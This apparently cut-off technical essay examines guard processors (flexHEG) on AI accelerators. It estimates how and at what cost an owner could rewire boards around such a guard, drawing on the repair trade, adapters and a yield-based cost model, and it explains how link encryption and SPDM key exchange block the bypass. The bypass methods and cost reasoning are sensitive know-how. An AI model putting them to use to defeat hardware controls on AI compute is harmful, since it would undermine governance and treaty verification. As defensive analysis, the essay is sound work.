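# Rewiring an AI accelerator around its guard processor, and how link encryption prevents it

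## What a guard processor does on an accelerator's links

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. NVIDIA designs most of those now in use, including the H100 and the newer Blackwell generation of graphics processors (GPUs). Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips and few firms can make them, so several proposals would govern AI through the chips. One family of proposals adds a guard processor, a small trusted processor on the connections that carry programs and data in and out of the accelerator. It can check the accelerator's work and stop it if the rules require.

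The most fully developed version is called flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It combines the guard, which the flexHEG reports call a Guarantee Processor, with a secure enclosure, a casing that shows signs of tampering or disables its contents when someone breaks in. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) presents the combination as a substitute for the trusted third party that rival states lack. For instance, a state could prove that it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without showing anyone the model.

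An accelerator's owner has the hardware, and with a good workshop might alter the circuit board so that the connections skip the guard processor. Such a connection is called a bypass. Making one requires board-level rework, which means removing, replacing or reconnecting parts on a finished board without changing the chips themselves. The main technical defense is to encrypt the links, so that a rewired accelerator can no longer exchange anything useful with whatever the owner has connected it to. Whether that works depends a good deal on what the links carry and where the guard sits.

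### What travels over the links

An accelerator cannot start work until a host computer sends it programs called kernels, which are short routines such as a matrix multiplication. It also needs data, namely the model's weights and training examples or users' requests. The accelerator keeps all this in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips inside its own package. HBM loses its contents when the power goes off, so every session begins by loading the kernels and data from outside.

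Training a large model also requires links between accelerators, because no single chip can do it in a reasonable time. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s (Petrie and Aarne 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*), and the accelerators in such a run must keep passing partial results to each other. An accelerator with dead links could keep computing with whatever was in its memory, but it could not receive new programs or data or send out its results. That makes the links a natural point of control, even for someone who knows little about the inside of the chip.

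Petrie and Aarne give the H100's bandwidth as about 128 GB/s over PCIe, the standard link between an accelerator and its host computer, and 900 GB/s over NVLink, NVIDIA's faster link between accelerators. Traffic between the chip and its HBM runs at about 3 TB/s but never leaves the package. They also describe the NVL72, a rack-scale system that joins 72 Blackwell GPUs. Each compute tray holds two boards, each with two Blackwell GPUs, one Grace processor (NVIDIA's own CPU) and two network cards.

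| Link | H100-class module | Blackwell tray in an NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe | About 128 GB/s; leads to the host computer and on to network cards and storage | Serves network cards, drives and the management module |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s; leads to other accelerators, directly or through switches | Leads to switches in separate trays, which join all 72 GPUs |
| Chip-to-chip link to the CPU | None; the host uses PCIe | Joins each Grace CPU to the two GPUs on its board |
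| Management connections | Slow lines to a controller that monitors power and other conditions | A replaceable management module on its own network |

Blackwell's NVLink is faster than the H100's, so the H100 figures are only a minimum for sizing a guard for Blackwell.

The inventory matters because a guard on one link cannot inspect traffic on the others. On an H100, a guard on PCIe would see the programs arrive from the host but would miss the traffic between accelerators on NVLink, which has about seven times the capacity of PCIe. In a Blackwell tray, the CPU has its own route to the GPUs, so a guard that watched only PCIe could miss the programs as well. Management connections belong in the inventory too, even though they are slow. Petrie and Aarne note that the NVL72's management module plugs in over PCIe and might be set up to read the accelerator's memory directly. They present this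 as a convenience for a guard placed in the module, but the same access would be just as useful to an owner trying to bypass a guard.

### The Interlock

Petrie and Aarne call a guard that sits in the data path an Interlock. In the full design, all programs and data must pass through the Interlock, or at least through a buffer it can read, before reaching the accelerator. The Interlock also encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure and controls which other devices hold the key to read it.

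*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) sketches a way for guards to enforce a limit on training compute. Each guard counts the arithmetic that went into an intermediate result and sends the count along with the result. The next guard adds its own count to those it receives. Because the counting starts from the model's random initial weights, the final sum is the total compute used to train it. If combining several results would push the total over an agreed threshold, the guard can block the operation. Capping the number of linked accelerators is simpler, since the guard only has to withhold encryption keys from any device beyond the permitted set.

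This arrangement is appealing because the guard can treat the accelerator as a black box. It does not have to rely on the chip's own reports of its activity, and chip designers do not have to share their plans. However, a guard in the data path must keep up with the traffic. Modern network cards, which already contain encryption hardware, handle up to 800 gigabits a second, or 100 GB/s. That is roughly enough for an H100's PCIe traffic, but only about a ninth of its NVLink traffic. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that the guard should ideally have direct access to a buffer and direct control of the encryption hardware, while other circuits do the rest of the work of moving data. They also describe an easier version in which the guard reads the buffer and something else handles the encryption.

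A guard can also keep some control without carrying any traffic. If it supplies or approves the keys that two accelerators use to encrypt their link, it can identify which devices are connected and refuse a pairing, although it does not inspect the data they send. This key-issuing guard does much less work than an in-path guard, but both rely on the same cryptography.

### Keys, encryption and tags

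Two devices that share a secret number, called a key, can scramble what they send so that nobody without the key can read it. Fast links usually use AES-GCM, a form of authenticated encryption, which both hides the data and attaches a short check value, called a tag, that only a holder of the key can compute. The receiver discards any message whose tag does not match.

Suppose the sender wants to encrypt and send the number 7, which is 0111 in binary. Both ends use the key and a message number to generate the same random-looking pad, say 1010. The sender compares the two strings bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, and sends the result, 1101. The receiver compares 1101 with its own copy of the pad in the same way and gets 0111 back.

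Now an intruder on the cable flips the last bit, and 1100 arrives. The receiver decodes it as 0110, or 6, so the intruder has changed the message without learning it.

The tag lets the receiver detect the alteration. Both ends also derive two more secret numbers from the shared key, say 6 and 5, and the second changes with each message. The sender reads its scrambled string 1101 as 13, multiplies by 6, adds 5 to get 83, and divides by 17. The remainder, 15, is the tag. The receiver reads the altered string as 12, and the same calculation gives 77 and a remainder of 9. Because 9 doesn't match the tag, the receiver rejects the message. To supply a matching tag, the intruder would have to know the secret 6 or guess correctly. AES-GCM follows the same pattern with 128-bit numbers, which makes a correct guess practically impossible.

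The pad does not depend on the data, so a chip can prepare it in advance and add almost no delay when the data arrives. The message number must never repeat under the same key. Petrie and Aarne warn that a single repeat can let an attacker work out secret key material.

The tag is the part of link encryption that matters against rewiring. Suppose an owner removes the guard and connects the accelerator to an ordinary server. The server can send a valid program, but it cannot produce a valid tag without the key. In encrypted-only mode, the accelerator ignores every frame (one unit of traffic on the link) that lacks proper encryption and a valid tag, so it does not run the program. If the accelerator also accepts plain frames, encryption does not stop this owner, who can send his programs unencrypted and has no need to read anyone's secrets.

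Link encryption uses two kinds of key. An identity key is a long-lived secret that a chip stores and uses to prove its identity. A session key is a temporary key that encrypts the traffic on a link and is stored in memory that loses its contents without power. Whether a guard can keep out an unapproved link partner (the device at the other end) depends on the key exchange, the procedure by which two devices agree on a session key. An authentication tag shows only that the sender held the key, so an owner who extracted a key from a guard could put it in any device.

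### Where the guard can sit and what removing it would take

Petrie and Aarne discuss several places to put a guard processor. For an engineer, it makes sense to order them by how hard the guard is to remove, starting with the hardest.

The guard is hardest to bypass when it is on the accelerator die itself. Signals between the guard and the rest of the chip then never reach the circuit board, so reworking the board achieves nothing. An owner would have to alter the silicon, probably with something like a focused ion beam machine, which cuts and rewires circuits on the scale of the chip's own features. Putting the guard on the die also prevents anyone from diverting accelerators at the factory before the guard is fitted, because the same manufacturing step makes both. The drawbacks are that this approach depends on the manufacturer and takes time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take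 one to four years to get the change into all leading designs and a further 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier work, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total.

The guard could also sit inside the package, the sealed unit that holds the accelerator die and its memory, either as a chiplet (a small separate die beside the main one) or as part of the HBM. To rewire around it, the owner would have to open the package and change the connections between dies, or replace the memory stack, which is much finer work than rework on a board. HBM is an attractive place for the guard because every leading accelerator needs it and few firms can make it. Today's HBM has little or no processor to reprogram, though memory makers are trying to add one. An Interlock this close to the die also has to handle terabytes of data a second.

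A guard can also be a separate chip on the circuit board. The 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues preferred this design, chiefly for trust, since outsiders can audit a small open-source chip more easily than a block inside a manufacturer's closed design. The same guard can also serve different accelerators. But the protected connection then runs over the board, where a skilled technician can reach it. To bypass the guard, the owner would need to connect the accelerator's side of the link directly to the outside. The interim report concedes that tampering, or interception in the supply chain, could yield unrestricted accelerators. According to a footnote, which contains much of the case for link encryption, the problem goes away if the accelerator is cryptographically paired with its guard, so that it will not run without that particular one.

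The network card is even easier to remove, but Petrie and Aarne find it the most promising place for outside developers to put a guard, and their proposed $10 million to $100 million programme centres on it. Network cards already sit between a server and the rest of the cluster, already contain encryption engines, and can be replaced without touching the accelerator. Amazon fits its own cards in its NVL72 systems. However, an owner could also put an ordinary card back, and some of the traffic bypasses the card. In an NVL72 rack, the Grace CPU sends programs to the GPUs over the chip-to-chip link, and the 72 GPUs exchange results over NVLink. A guard on the network card could try to make up for this by reading HBM over PCIe, but Petrie and Aarne caution that a sophisticated owner might fake those readings, which pass through several other components.

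The last option is an add-on, either a device in a spare PCIe slot or a modified management module. Neither is on the main data path, and an owner could unplug either one or feed it false readings. Add-ons suit a scheme in which inspectors visit and look for missing parts, but they are poor at preventing violations.

Petrie and Aarne say that retrofitted parts may be easier to decouple than integrated ones. An accelerator that left the factory without a guard has links designed to work without one, so removing the guard means restoring the original connections. With an integrated guard, the owner would have to create a connection that never existed. For retrofits, Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting an enclosure at the same time. The other defence is pairing by keys, which requires an accelerator that can store a key and will not work without the right partner. A retrofit can use this defence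 only if the chip already has that ability.

### Where the idea came from, and whether anyone has built it

David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the flexHEG concept and worked on it at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024), a short memo, was the first to describe the design. Its first requirement is that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check" without leaving the device permanently dead, even through highly sophisticated physical tampering. The memo also contains an early form of the Interlock, a rule that programs must pass through the compliance processor before they can load. It expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

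The interim report followed the same month. It mentioned a demonstration unit then being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, and did not claim that the unit would be fully secure. The guard seems to be a separate chip partly because of that demonstration. In his February 2025 talk *flexHEG*, Davidad explained that the original design had a separate die because the team planned to show the idea on a current NVIDIA processor, and that in a future chip the guard could share the die with the accelerator.

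ARIA then commissioned a three-part report, which appeared in 2025. Part I is the overview by Petrie and colleagues, Part II is Petrie and Aarne's study of the hardware, and Part III, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), deals with international agreements. The report sets a weaker standard than the memo. Part I expects that early versions may have to compromise on security. Part II accepts evidence of tampering as enough for schemes that only verify past use, and judges that nation-state attackers can likely defeat the best enclosures available. The memo's demand remains the right test for a guard meant to bind a state that has decided to break its commitments, but nobody has shown how to meet it.

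No public report of a finished or deployed accelerator with a guard on its links had come to light by October 2026. That is fairly weak evidence that none exists, since a government or a chip maker might have reasons to keep quiet. Ammann and Dalrymple's essay *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, which IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) published after the three-part report, asks for a three-year programme of around $30 million to reach a mature prototype. This suggests that they did not think one existed. Petrie and Aarne mention one working flexHEG prototype, but it measures an accelerator's power consumption from outside and has no control over the links.

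Some of the cryptography already ships. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the company fuses a private signing key into its Blackwell GPUs at manufacture, and its HGX B200 and B300 systems can encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA built this to protect customers' data and models, and it includes no guard processor or rule about what the owner may run.

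Nobody has publicly rewired an accelerator around its guard processor, because there is no guard processor to rewire around. The designers still anticipated the attack. The interim report raises a concern about separate chips, and Part II's list of threats includes both physical tampering with the components that enforce restrictions, and bridge devices that secretly join clusters meant to stay apart.

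## Estimating who could rewire the boards and at what cost

No guarded accelerator is available to test, so the best evidence on the cost of rewiring one comes from workshops in China that repair and rebuild NVIDIA boards, although their work is slightly different. The cost depends heavily on how many boards the owner has to alter. Stealing a model's weights might require only one, while training a leading model on unguarded accelerators requires thousands that can run together for weeks.

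### Who would want to do it

In an appendix on threats, Petrie and Aarne describe four settings for a guard, each with a different opponent. A covert adversary cheats only if it can stay undetected, while an overt one breaks the rules openly.

| Setting | Adversary | Covert or overt | Altered boards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | An AI developer under regulation | Covert | A few could help; a large forbidden training run takes thousands |
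| Treaty verification | A state that has agreed to limits and checks | Covert | Usually thousands |
| Treaty enforcement | A state whose own chips should stop it from breaking the rules | Either | Thousands to millions |
| Protection of a developer's property | Outside thieves or a rogue employee | Usually covert | One may be enough |

A company under domestic regulation is the most constrained. Petrie and Aarne expect the risk of whistleblowers to limit any scheme to a few trusted employees. If inspectors check devices at random, the company must either tamper in ways that are hard to spot or tamper with only a few devices that it can plausibly report as lost. They cite as an example the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees took part in changes that let cars pass tests they should have failed.

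A few altered boards would add little to a company's computing power and would be more useful for connecting two clusters that the rules keep apart. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that getting around norms on AI development would take a large number of compromised chips. They accept that malicious actors would probably still find small amounts of unregistered computing power, but think the system could govern the most powerful models anyway.

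In treaty verification the adversary is a state, and almost by definition a covert one, since a state willing to break the treaty openly would have no reason to fake evidence of compliance. It could assign hundreds of specialists to the rewiring. If it helped design or manufacture the guards, it could also have left a weakness in them, for example in the enclosure. Foreign intelligence services, surprise inspections and tamper-evident packaging would still limit what it could do.

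Treaty enforcement is the hardest setting. A state that has decided to leave the agreement doesn't have to hide its work, and Petrie and Aarne imagine it assigning thousands of technical experts to find a flaw and then exploiting it across its whole fleet. Inspectors can report this but can't stop it, so the only remaining obstacles are the difficulty of the work and the time it takes.

In the last setting, the guard protects a developer from thieves. Petrie and Aarne point out that one compromised device could be enough to leak valuable model weights, for instance from a data centre that serves users. They do not label these thieves covert or overt. A rogue employee has to work unseen, but a thief who has taken the machine does not.

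Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a lock inside the chip itself. The lock is mainly meant to withstand a secret project outside government, with around $1 billion and a lot of hardware expertise, that wants to unlock chips at scale without anyone noticing. A more ambitious goal is to withstand a state that does it openly. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, which is the same order of magnitude as the 16,000 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.

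### What a rewired board has to do

To bypass the guard processor, the owner must connect the accelerator to another device that supports the same link protocol. When two chips start up a fast link, they exchange test patterns, agree on a speed and adjust their circuits to suit the wiring between them. If the device at the other end can't take part in this, the link won't start.

The wiring also has to carry clean signals. The H100's PCIe link carries 128 GB/s, counting both directions across 16 lanes, so each lane carries about 32 gigabits a second each way. Each bit lasts about 31 trillionths of a second, during which the signal travels roughly 5 millimetres along a circuit board. A poor joint or a few millimetres of leftover wiring can reflect part of the signal into the bits that follow, causing the receiver to misread them. The link can resend damaged data, but it slows down or fails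 if there are too many errors. A connection can therefore pass a simple electrical test and still be unusable at full speed.

PCIe is the easier link to rewire. It is an open standard, so almost any server can act as the link partner, and test equipment is on general sale. Mediocre rewiring can also work, because the two ends can fall back to an older, slower version of the standard. At half speed the H100 would still have 64 GB/s to its host, which is plenty for loading programs.

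Some owners might not even need to solder. Wccftech's *SXM-To-PCIe Adapter Board Will Let Users Convert NVIDIA's Top H100 AI GPUs* describes a listing on Goofish, a Chinese marketplace, for an adapter that connects an H100 in NVIDIA's plug-in module format (SXM5) to an ordinary PCIe slot of the previous generation. The listing is weak evidence that the adapter works well, but the idea is plausible. If the guard sits on the large board that the modules plug into, the owner can unplug the module and use it elsewhere without the guard. Bypassing the guard requires reworking a board only if the guard is on the module, between the chip and the connector.

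NVLink is harder to rewire than PCIe because it is NVIDIA's own technology, and an owner lacks public documentation and easy access to test tools. The device at the other end of the link must be another NVIDIA accelerator or an NVIDIA switch, but an owner with a data centre has plenty of those. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether an attacker with physical access could read unencrypted NVLink traffic. The reply was yes, with some practical obstacles. Equipment to decode NVLink is probably harder to get than the PCIe equivalent, the attacker would probably have to modify the board's wiring, and the change might disturb the signal enough to slow the link or corrupt data.

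That reply concerned eavesdropping, where a disturbed signal might alert the victim. An owner who rewires his own board has no victim to alert, but he needs the link to work properly, so a disturbed signal is at least as serious a problem for him.

The H100 also has more NVLink links to reconnect than the older A100. NextPCB, a circuit-board maker, reports that the A100 has 12 links of 50 GB/s each. At the same rate, the H100 would need 18 links to reach its 900 GB/s. NextPCB also considers the H100 far more demanding of its circuit board than the A100, though as a board maker it has some interest in saying so. In an NVL72 rack, a new connection would also have to reach the separate switch trays.

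The owner may not need to restore all of the bandwidth. Petrie and Aarne note that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have about half the H100's NVLink bandwidth. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of proposed mechanisms, reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, so slow links are still far from replacing NVLink for frontier models. But an owner who restored PCIe and half of the NVLink links would have a very useful machine, and one who restored only PCIe could run many smaller models.

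### What the repair trade shows

*In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (Reuters, published by BNN Bloomberg, 2025) describes about a dozen small companies offering to repair NVIDIA's AI chips, mainly H100s and A100s, which the United States does not allow into China. One Shenzhen firm had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. By July 2025 it was repairing up to 500 a month and had a test room for 256 servers that simulated its customers' data centres. Another firm, which used to rent out GPUs, could repair up to 200 a month.

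The larger firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan per repair, or about $1,400 to $2,800, and the other charged about 10% of the chip's original price. The sources were anonymous, and firms like these have a reason to exaggerate their capacity, so the prices are probably more reliable than the volumes. Customers were paying for the repairs, which suggests that many of the repaired boards worked, although an NVIDIA spokesperson called using restricted products without approved support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically".

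If all dozen firms could handle between 200 and 500 boards a month, they would finish 10,000 in about two to four months. This estimate is generous because it accepts the firms' own figures and assumes that the firms Reuters did not interview are as large as those it did. The larger firm alone would need 20 months.

The shops' work includes software tests, fan repairs, diagnosing and repairing circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs*, they can probably also replace small electrical components, mend damaged pins and resolder the GPU package to its board. A cracked die or a package whose internal layers have separated can't be repaired. The shops can therefore probably do delicate work around the package but not much inside it, so a guard inside the package would probably be beyond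 them.

Technicians in a related trade go further and move GPUs onto new boards. Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules turn Nvidia RTX 4090 24GB* explains how they double the memory of NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card, to make it more useful for AI. The $142 kit contains a redesigned circuit board with most of its parts already in place. The technician transfers the GPU and memory chips from the old card and adds more memory, which brings the cost to about $430. The finished cards sold for about $3,320 in China. The work takes specialised soldering skills and expensive tools, but the technician doesn't have to design the board.

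TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes the same kind of work on a factory line. In a video from Bilibili, a Chinese video site, robotic arms remove the GPUs from gaming cards, machines place them on slimmer boards that fit in servers, and automated equipment solders and inspects the result. The video gives no failure rate. TweakTown also thinks the trade is growing and that newer RTX 4080 conversions look less like one-off repair jobs.

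This is more worrying for a guard on the circuit board than the repairs are. Instead of patching the existing board, an owner might move the accelerator to a new board without a guard, which should also give cleaner signals than a patch would. The rebuilt RTX 5090 uses the same generation of PCIe as the H100, so somebody in this trade can design a board for that generation, even if the rebuilt cards don't all run at full speed.

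Rerouting a data-centre accelerator is not quite the same as any of this work. A repairer restores a design that NVIDIA has already made to work, and can compare the faulty board with a good one. Someone rerouting a link has to create a design, test it at full speed and find out whether the accelerator accepts it. The gaming cards have no NVLink, so converting them gives no evidence about rerouting that harder link. Their packages are also much simpler than the H100's, which has its memory inside.

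Another difference is the firmware, the low-level code that starts and controls the chip. The RTX 4090 conversion relied on modified leaked firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that an H100 checks that its firmware has a valid signature before running it. A bypass that works with NVIDIA's own firmware would pass this check, but one that needs different firmware would have to defeat it, which takes more than soldering skills.

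The trade is strong evidence that skilled labour exists and is cheap compared with the chips. It is reasonable evidence that a workshop could restore a PCIe connection on a new board, but almost no evidence about NVLink.

### A cost model

Suppose an owner wants 10,000 working boards without guards, and nine in ten attempts succeed. He has to attempt about 11,111 boards and ruins 1,111 of them. If labour costs $2,500 per attempt and each board is worth $30,000, he spends $27.8 million on labour and loses $33.3 million in boards. If he also spent $5 million working out how to do it, the total is about $66 million, or $6,600 for each working board.

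In general:

Cost per working bypassed board = F/N + c/y + V(1 − y)/y

Here F is the one-time development cost, N the number of working boards, c the labour cost per attempt, y the yield (the share of attempts that succeed) and V the value of a board. The estimate leaves out the price of the boards that end up working, since the owner already has them. With the same values but only 100 working boards, the cost is about $56,000 per board, $50,000 of which is development cost.

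The inputs vary in quality. The labour figure is within the range that the larger repair firm charges. For the value of a board, BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese firms had ordered roughly 2 million H200s, the H100's successor, for more than $54 billion, or about $27,000 each. Scarcity raises prices, and TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* gives $45,000 to $53,000 for an H100 on the Chinese black market.

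Newer chips cost even more. Reuters reported in 2025 that a server with eight Blackwell B200s cost more than 3 million yuan in China, or about $52,000 per GPU including the rest of the server. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the price of a black-market rack of B300s at $2.8 million by November 2026. If such a rack holds 32 to 72 GPUs, each costs between $39,000 and $88,000. At $80,000 a board, the bypass in the example would cost about $12,200 instead of $6,600.

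The development cost and the yield are guesses. Five million dollars would pay 20 engineers $250,000 each for a year but would not cover the boards they ruin while learning. A hundred ruined boards would add $3 million. At scale, the yield matters much more than the development cost, and no one has published a yield for this kind of work.

| Yield | Lost boards, per working board | Total cost at N = 10,000 | Total cost at N = 100 |
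|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $300 | $3,300 | $52,800 |
| 90% | $3,300 | $6,600 | $56,100 |
| 70% | $12,900 | $16,900 | $66,400 |
| 50% | $30,000 | $35,500 | $85,000 |
| 30% | $70,000 | $78,800 | $128,300 |

At 10,000 boards, most of the owner's cost comes from failed boards. Halving the labour cost at a 50% yield would save $2,500 per working board, while raising the yield to 70% would save more than $18,000. The estimate counts every ruined board as a total loss, so the costs in the lower rows are somewhat too high, since a technician could sometimes try again or salvage the chip.

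NVLink probably belongs in those lower rows. If a technician has a 95% chance of restoring any one link, the yield for a single PCIe link is 95%, and the cost at 10,000 boards is about $4,700. At the same success rate, if all 18 NVLink links on an H100 had to work and their failures were independent, the yield would be 0.95^18, or about 40%, and the cost would rise to roughly $52,000. This is close to a worst case, because an owner who needed only half the links would have a much higher yield.

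A failed rework similarly puts more hardware at risk on the Blackwell boards in an NVL72 rack, because each board has two GPUs and a CPU. If a failure on either GPU ruins the board, a 90% success rate per GPU becomes 81% for the pair. That raises the cost per working GPU from $6,600 to about $10,600, not counting the lost CPU.

Yield should also account for whether boards keep working in a cluster after they pass a bench test. Meta's Llama 3 run, which used ordinary boards, had 466 interruptions in 54 days, according to Petrie and Aarne, and hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected ones. If rework gave each of 10,000 boards an extra 1% chance of failing in any month, the cluster would have about three more failures a day, some of which would interrupt the whole training run. The test room that imitates a data centre suggests that the repair trade knows about this problem.

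### Is it cheap enough to be worth doing?

Petrie and Aarne require only that, for most actors in most circumstances, bypassing the guard costs more than the actor gains from it. By the example's figures, a large-scale PCIe bypass adds about 22% to the price of a $30,000 accelerator, which would not deter anyone with a serious reason to do it.

A secret project could also buy unguarded accelerators on the black market. A guarded board bought for $30,000 and rewired for $6,600 costs $36,600, which is below TechSpot's black-market price range for an H100. Rewiring stays cheaper until the yield falls to between 62% and 73%, depending on which end of that range applies. Unguarded chips would probably become more expensive if guards became common.

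On the same figures, if the $1 billion project that Petrie describes had to buy all its accelerators as well as rewire them, it could get 10,000 working ones for about $366 million at a 90% yield or $655 million at 50%. It would run out of money only if the yield fell below about a third. Buildings, power and networking would use up some of the budget, but cost alone does not rule the project out, and inspectors and informants would be a greater concern.

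The development cost seems to be a real barrier to rewiring a small number of boards, but it may be much lower than estimated. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) describes physical interposition equipment for memory buses built for under $1,000, where earlier work had cited about $170,000. If the development cost in the example were too high by the same factor, 100 boards would cost about $6,400 each instead of $56,000.

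Someone else might also pay the design cost. The RTX 4090 kit exists because one designer spread that cost over many customers, and a technician can now buy the kit for $142. If a similar kit appeared for a guarded accelerator, N would be the total number of boards that all buyers altered, and a company that wanted ten of them would pay little more per board than one that wanted thousands. A state working covertly has good reason to keep its design to itself, but a commercial workshop has an incentive to sell its design.

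A thief who needs one board can't spread the cost unless he buys a kit, so he might pay the full $5 million. That would deter most criminals but probably not a state that wanted a leading model's weights.

By contrast, money is not much of an obstacle for a state that breaks a treaty openly, and time may matter more. Two thousand experts at $100,000 a year would cost $200 million, or $200 per board for a million boards. But a dozen workshops that each handled 500 boards a month would take almost 14 years to alter a million, and the chips would be long out of date by then. The state would have to build factory lines like the one in the RTX 5090 video, and it might do that before it announced anything. Boards also lose value while they wait. A $30,000 accelerator that is useful for about three years loses more than $800 a month, so a three-month queue costs as much as the labour.

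It therefore makes sense for a guard's designer to lower the attacker's yield and raise the effort each board takes. Doubling the development cost adds only $500 per board at N = 10,000, so keeping the board layout secret would help little. Cutting the yield from 90% to 50% multiplies the cost by more than five. An enclosure that disables the accelerator when opened lowers the yield directly. Petrie's on-chip lock has a similar effect because it puts thousands of separate checking circuits in each chip. An attacker has to defeat most of them without damaging nearby logic, then start again on the next chip. A separate guard chip on the board offers neither protection by itself.

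Link encryption can reduce the yield without making the soldering harder, because even a board with perfect signals counts as a failure if its link partner lacks the key.

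## Assigning link keys so that a rewired accelerator is cut off

Both ends of the link hold the session key, because the accelerator needs the sender's key to check the tags on what it receives. Without that key, it would reject the guard's messages. The defence therefore depends on the claim that no third device can obtain a matching key.

The accelerator also has to authenticate whatever is at the other end of the link and refuse to work if the check fails. Security designs for computers mostly protect an honest host from a doubtful device. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (de Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues, 2026) describes an emulated computer whose start-up firmware authenticates every PCIe and USB device and blocks any that fail. One attacker in its threat model is an assembly-line worker who swaps a soldered part for a malicious one. With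 a guarded accelerator, the owner controls the host and may be the attacker, so the important check is the accelerator authenticating the host. In the emulated system, each device also authenticates the firmware. All the added checks raised the processor cycles spent on start-up firmware by 8% on average, which is a small increase for something that happens once per start.

### Where the encryption has to end

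A guard on the circuit board can't prevent a bypass if the encryption stops at the guard. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ccAI*, built something close to an in-path guard for PCIe, although for a different purpose. They used an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, as a controller between the server and the accelerator. The controller checks each packet's sender, type and destination address, blocks those that its rules forbid, decrypts the sensitive ones and passes them on. It worked with five accelerators from three makers, including NVIDIA's A100, and slowed the language models they tested by 0.05% to 5.67%.

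Because the controller sends the accelerators unencrypted data, they needed no changes, but an owner could also take the A100 out and run it in an ordinary server. Wang and colleagues protect the unencrypted connection by sealing the controller and the accelerator in a chassis with pressure and temperature sensors, whose readings a remote customer can check. This is a sensible defence against a cloud company that spies on its customers, since a customer who sees a bad reading can withhold the data. It wouldn't stop an owner who wants to use the accelerator himself.

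To stop the attacker, the accelerator has to decrypt and check the traffic inside its own chip, or at least inside its package. The wiring between the guard and the accelerator then carries only encrypted frames, and a device connected to that wiring is useless without the key.

### Setting up a session

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF, defines messages that two devices can use to prove their identities and agree on a key. NVIDIA is among the companies building it into their hardware. The sequence below follows the account by de Freitas and colleagues, with the accelerator and the guard as the two devices.

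Each chip starts with an identity key pair. It keeps the private key and signs messages with it, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. The manufacturer signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to that chip. SPDM does not specify how to generate or protect private keys, so their safety depends on the chip maker. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for defending against the most capable states, calls for accelerators with a hardware-provisioned identity and secure key storage.

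When the link starts, the two devices agree on a protocol version and a set of algorithms, and exchange certificates. The accelerator then sends the guard a random number. The guard signs it together with a record of the messages so far, and the accelerator checks the signature against the guard's public key. Because the number is new each time, an owner can't replay an old signature. Signing the record exposes any attempt to alter the earlier messages, for instance to make both devices use weaker encryption. The guard checks the accelerator in the same way, and since version 1.2 SPDM has recommended combining this mutual check with the key exchange. The accelerator can also request signed measurements of the guard's firmware, which would show whether someone had replaced the firmware.

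A valid signature shows which device is at the other end, but the accelerator also needs a stored rule for deciding whether to work with that device. It could accept only one guard, whose public key it stores, or any guard with a certificate from a particular authority. Pairing with one guard is stricter, but if that guard breaks down, the accelerator is useless until an authorized person pairs it with another. Accepting any certified guard makes repairs easy, but a private key extracted from one guard would then work on every accelerator. An owner could spread the cost of a single extraction over 10,000 boards, whereas pairing would force him to repeat the extraction for each board.

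The two devices then create a session key, usually by a method called Diffie–Hellman. Suppose they both use the public numbers 3 and 17. The guard picks a secret number, 6, calculates 3^6 = 729, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, 15. The accelerator picks 7, calculates 3^7 = 2,187, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, 11. The guard then raises 11 to the power 6, and the accelerator raises 15 to the power 7. When they divide their results by 17, both get a remainder of 8, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper who recorded the 15 and the 11 would have to work out one of the secret powers, which is easy with numbers this small but infeasible for ordinary computers with the much larger numbers used in practice. Petrie and Aarne would like guards to use public-key methods that also withstand a quantum computer.

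Any device can do this arithmetic, including one that belongs to the owner, so each side uses its identity key to sign the numbers it sends. If a device in the middle replaced the guard's 15 with its own number, the signature wouldn't match. If it forwarded everything unchanged, the handshake would succeed, but the device would never learn the 8 and could only relay the encrypted traffic.

### Counters and fresh keys

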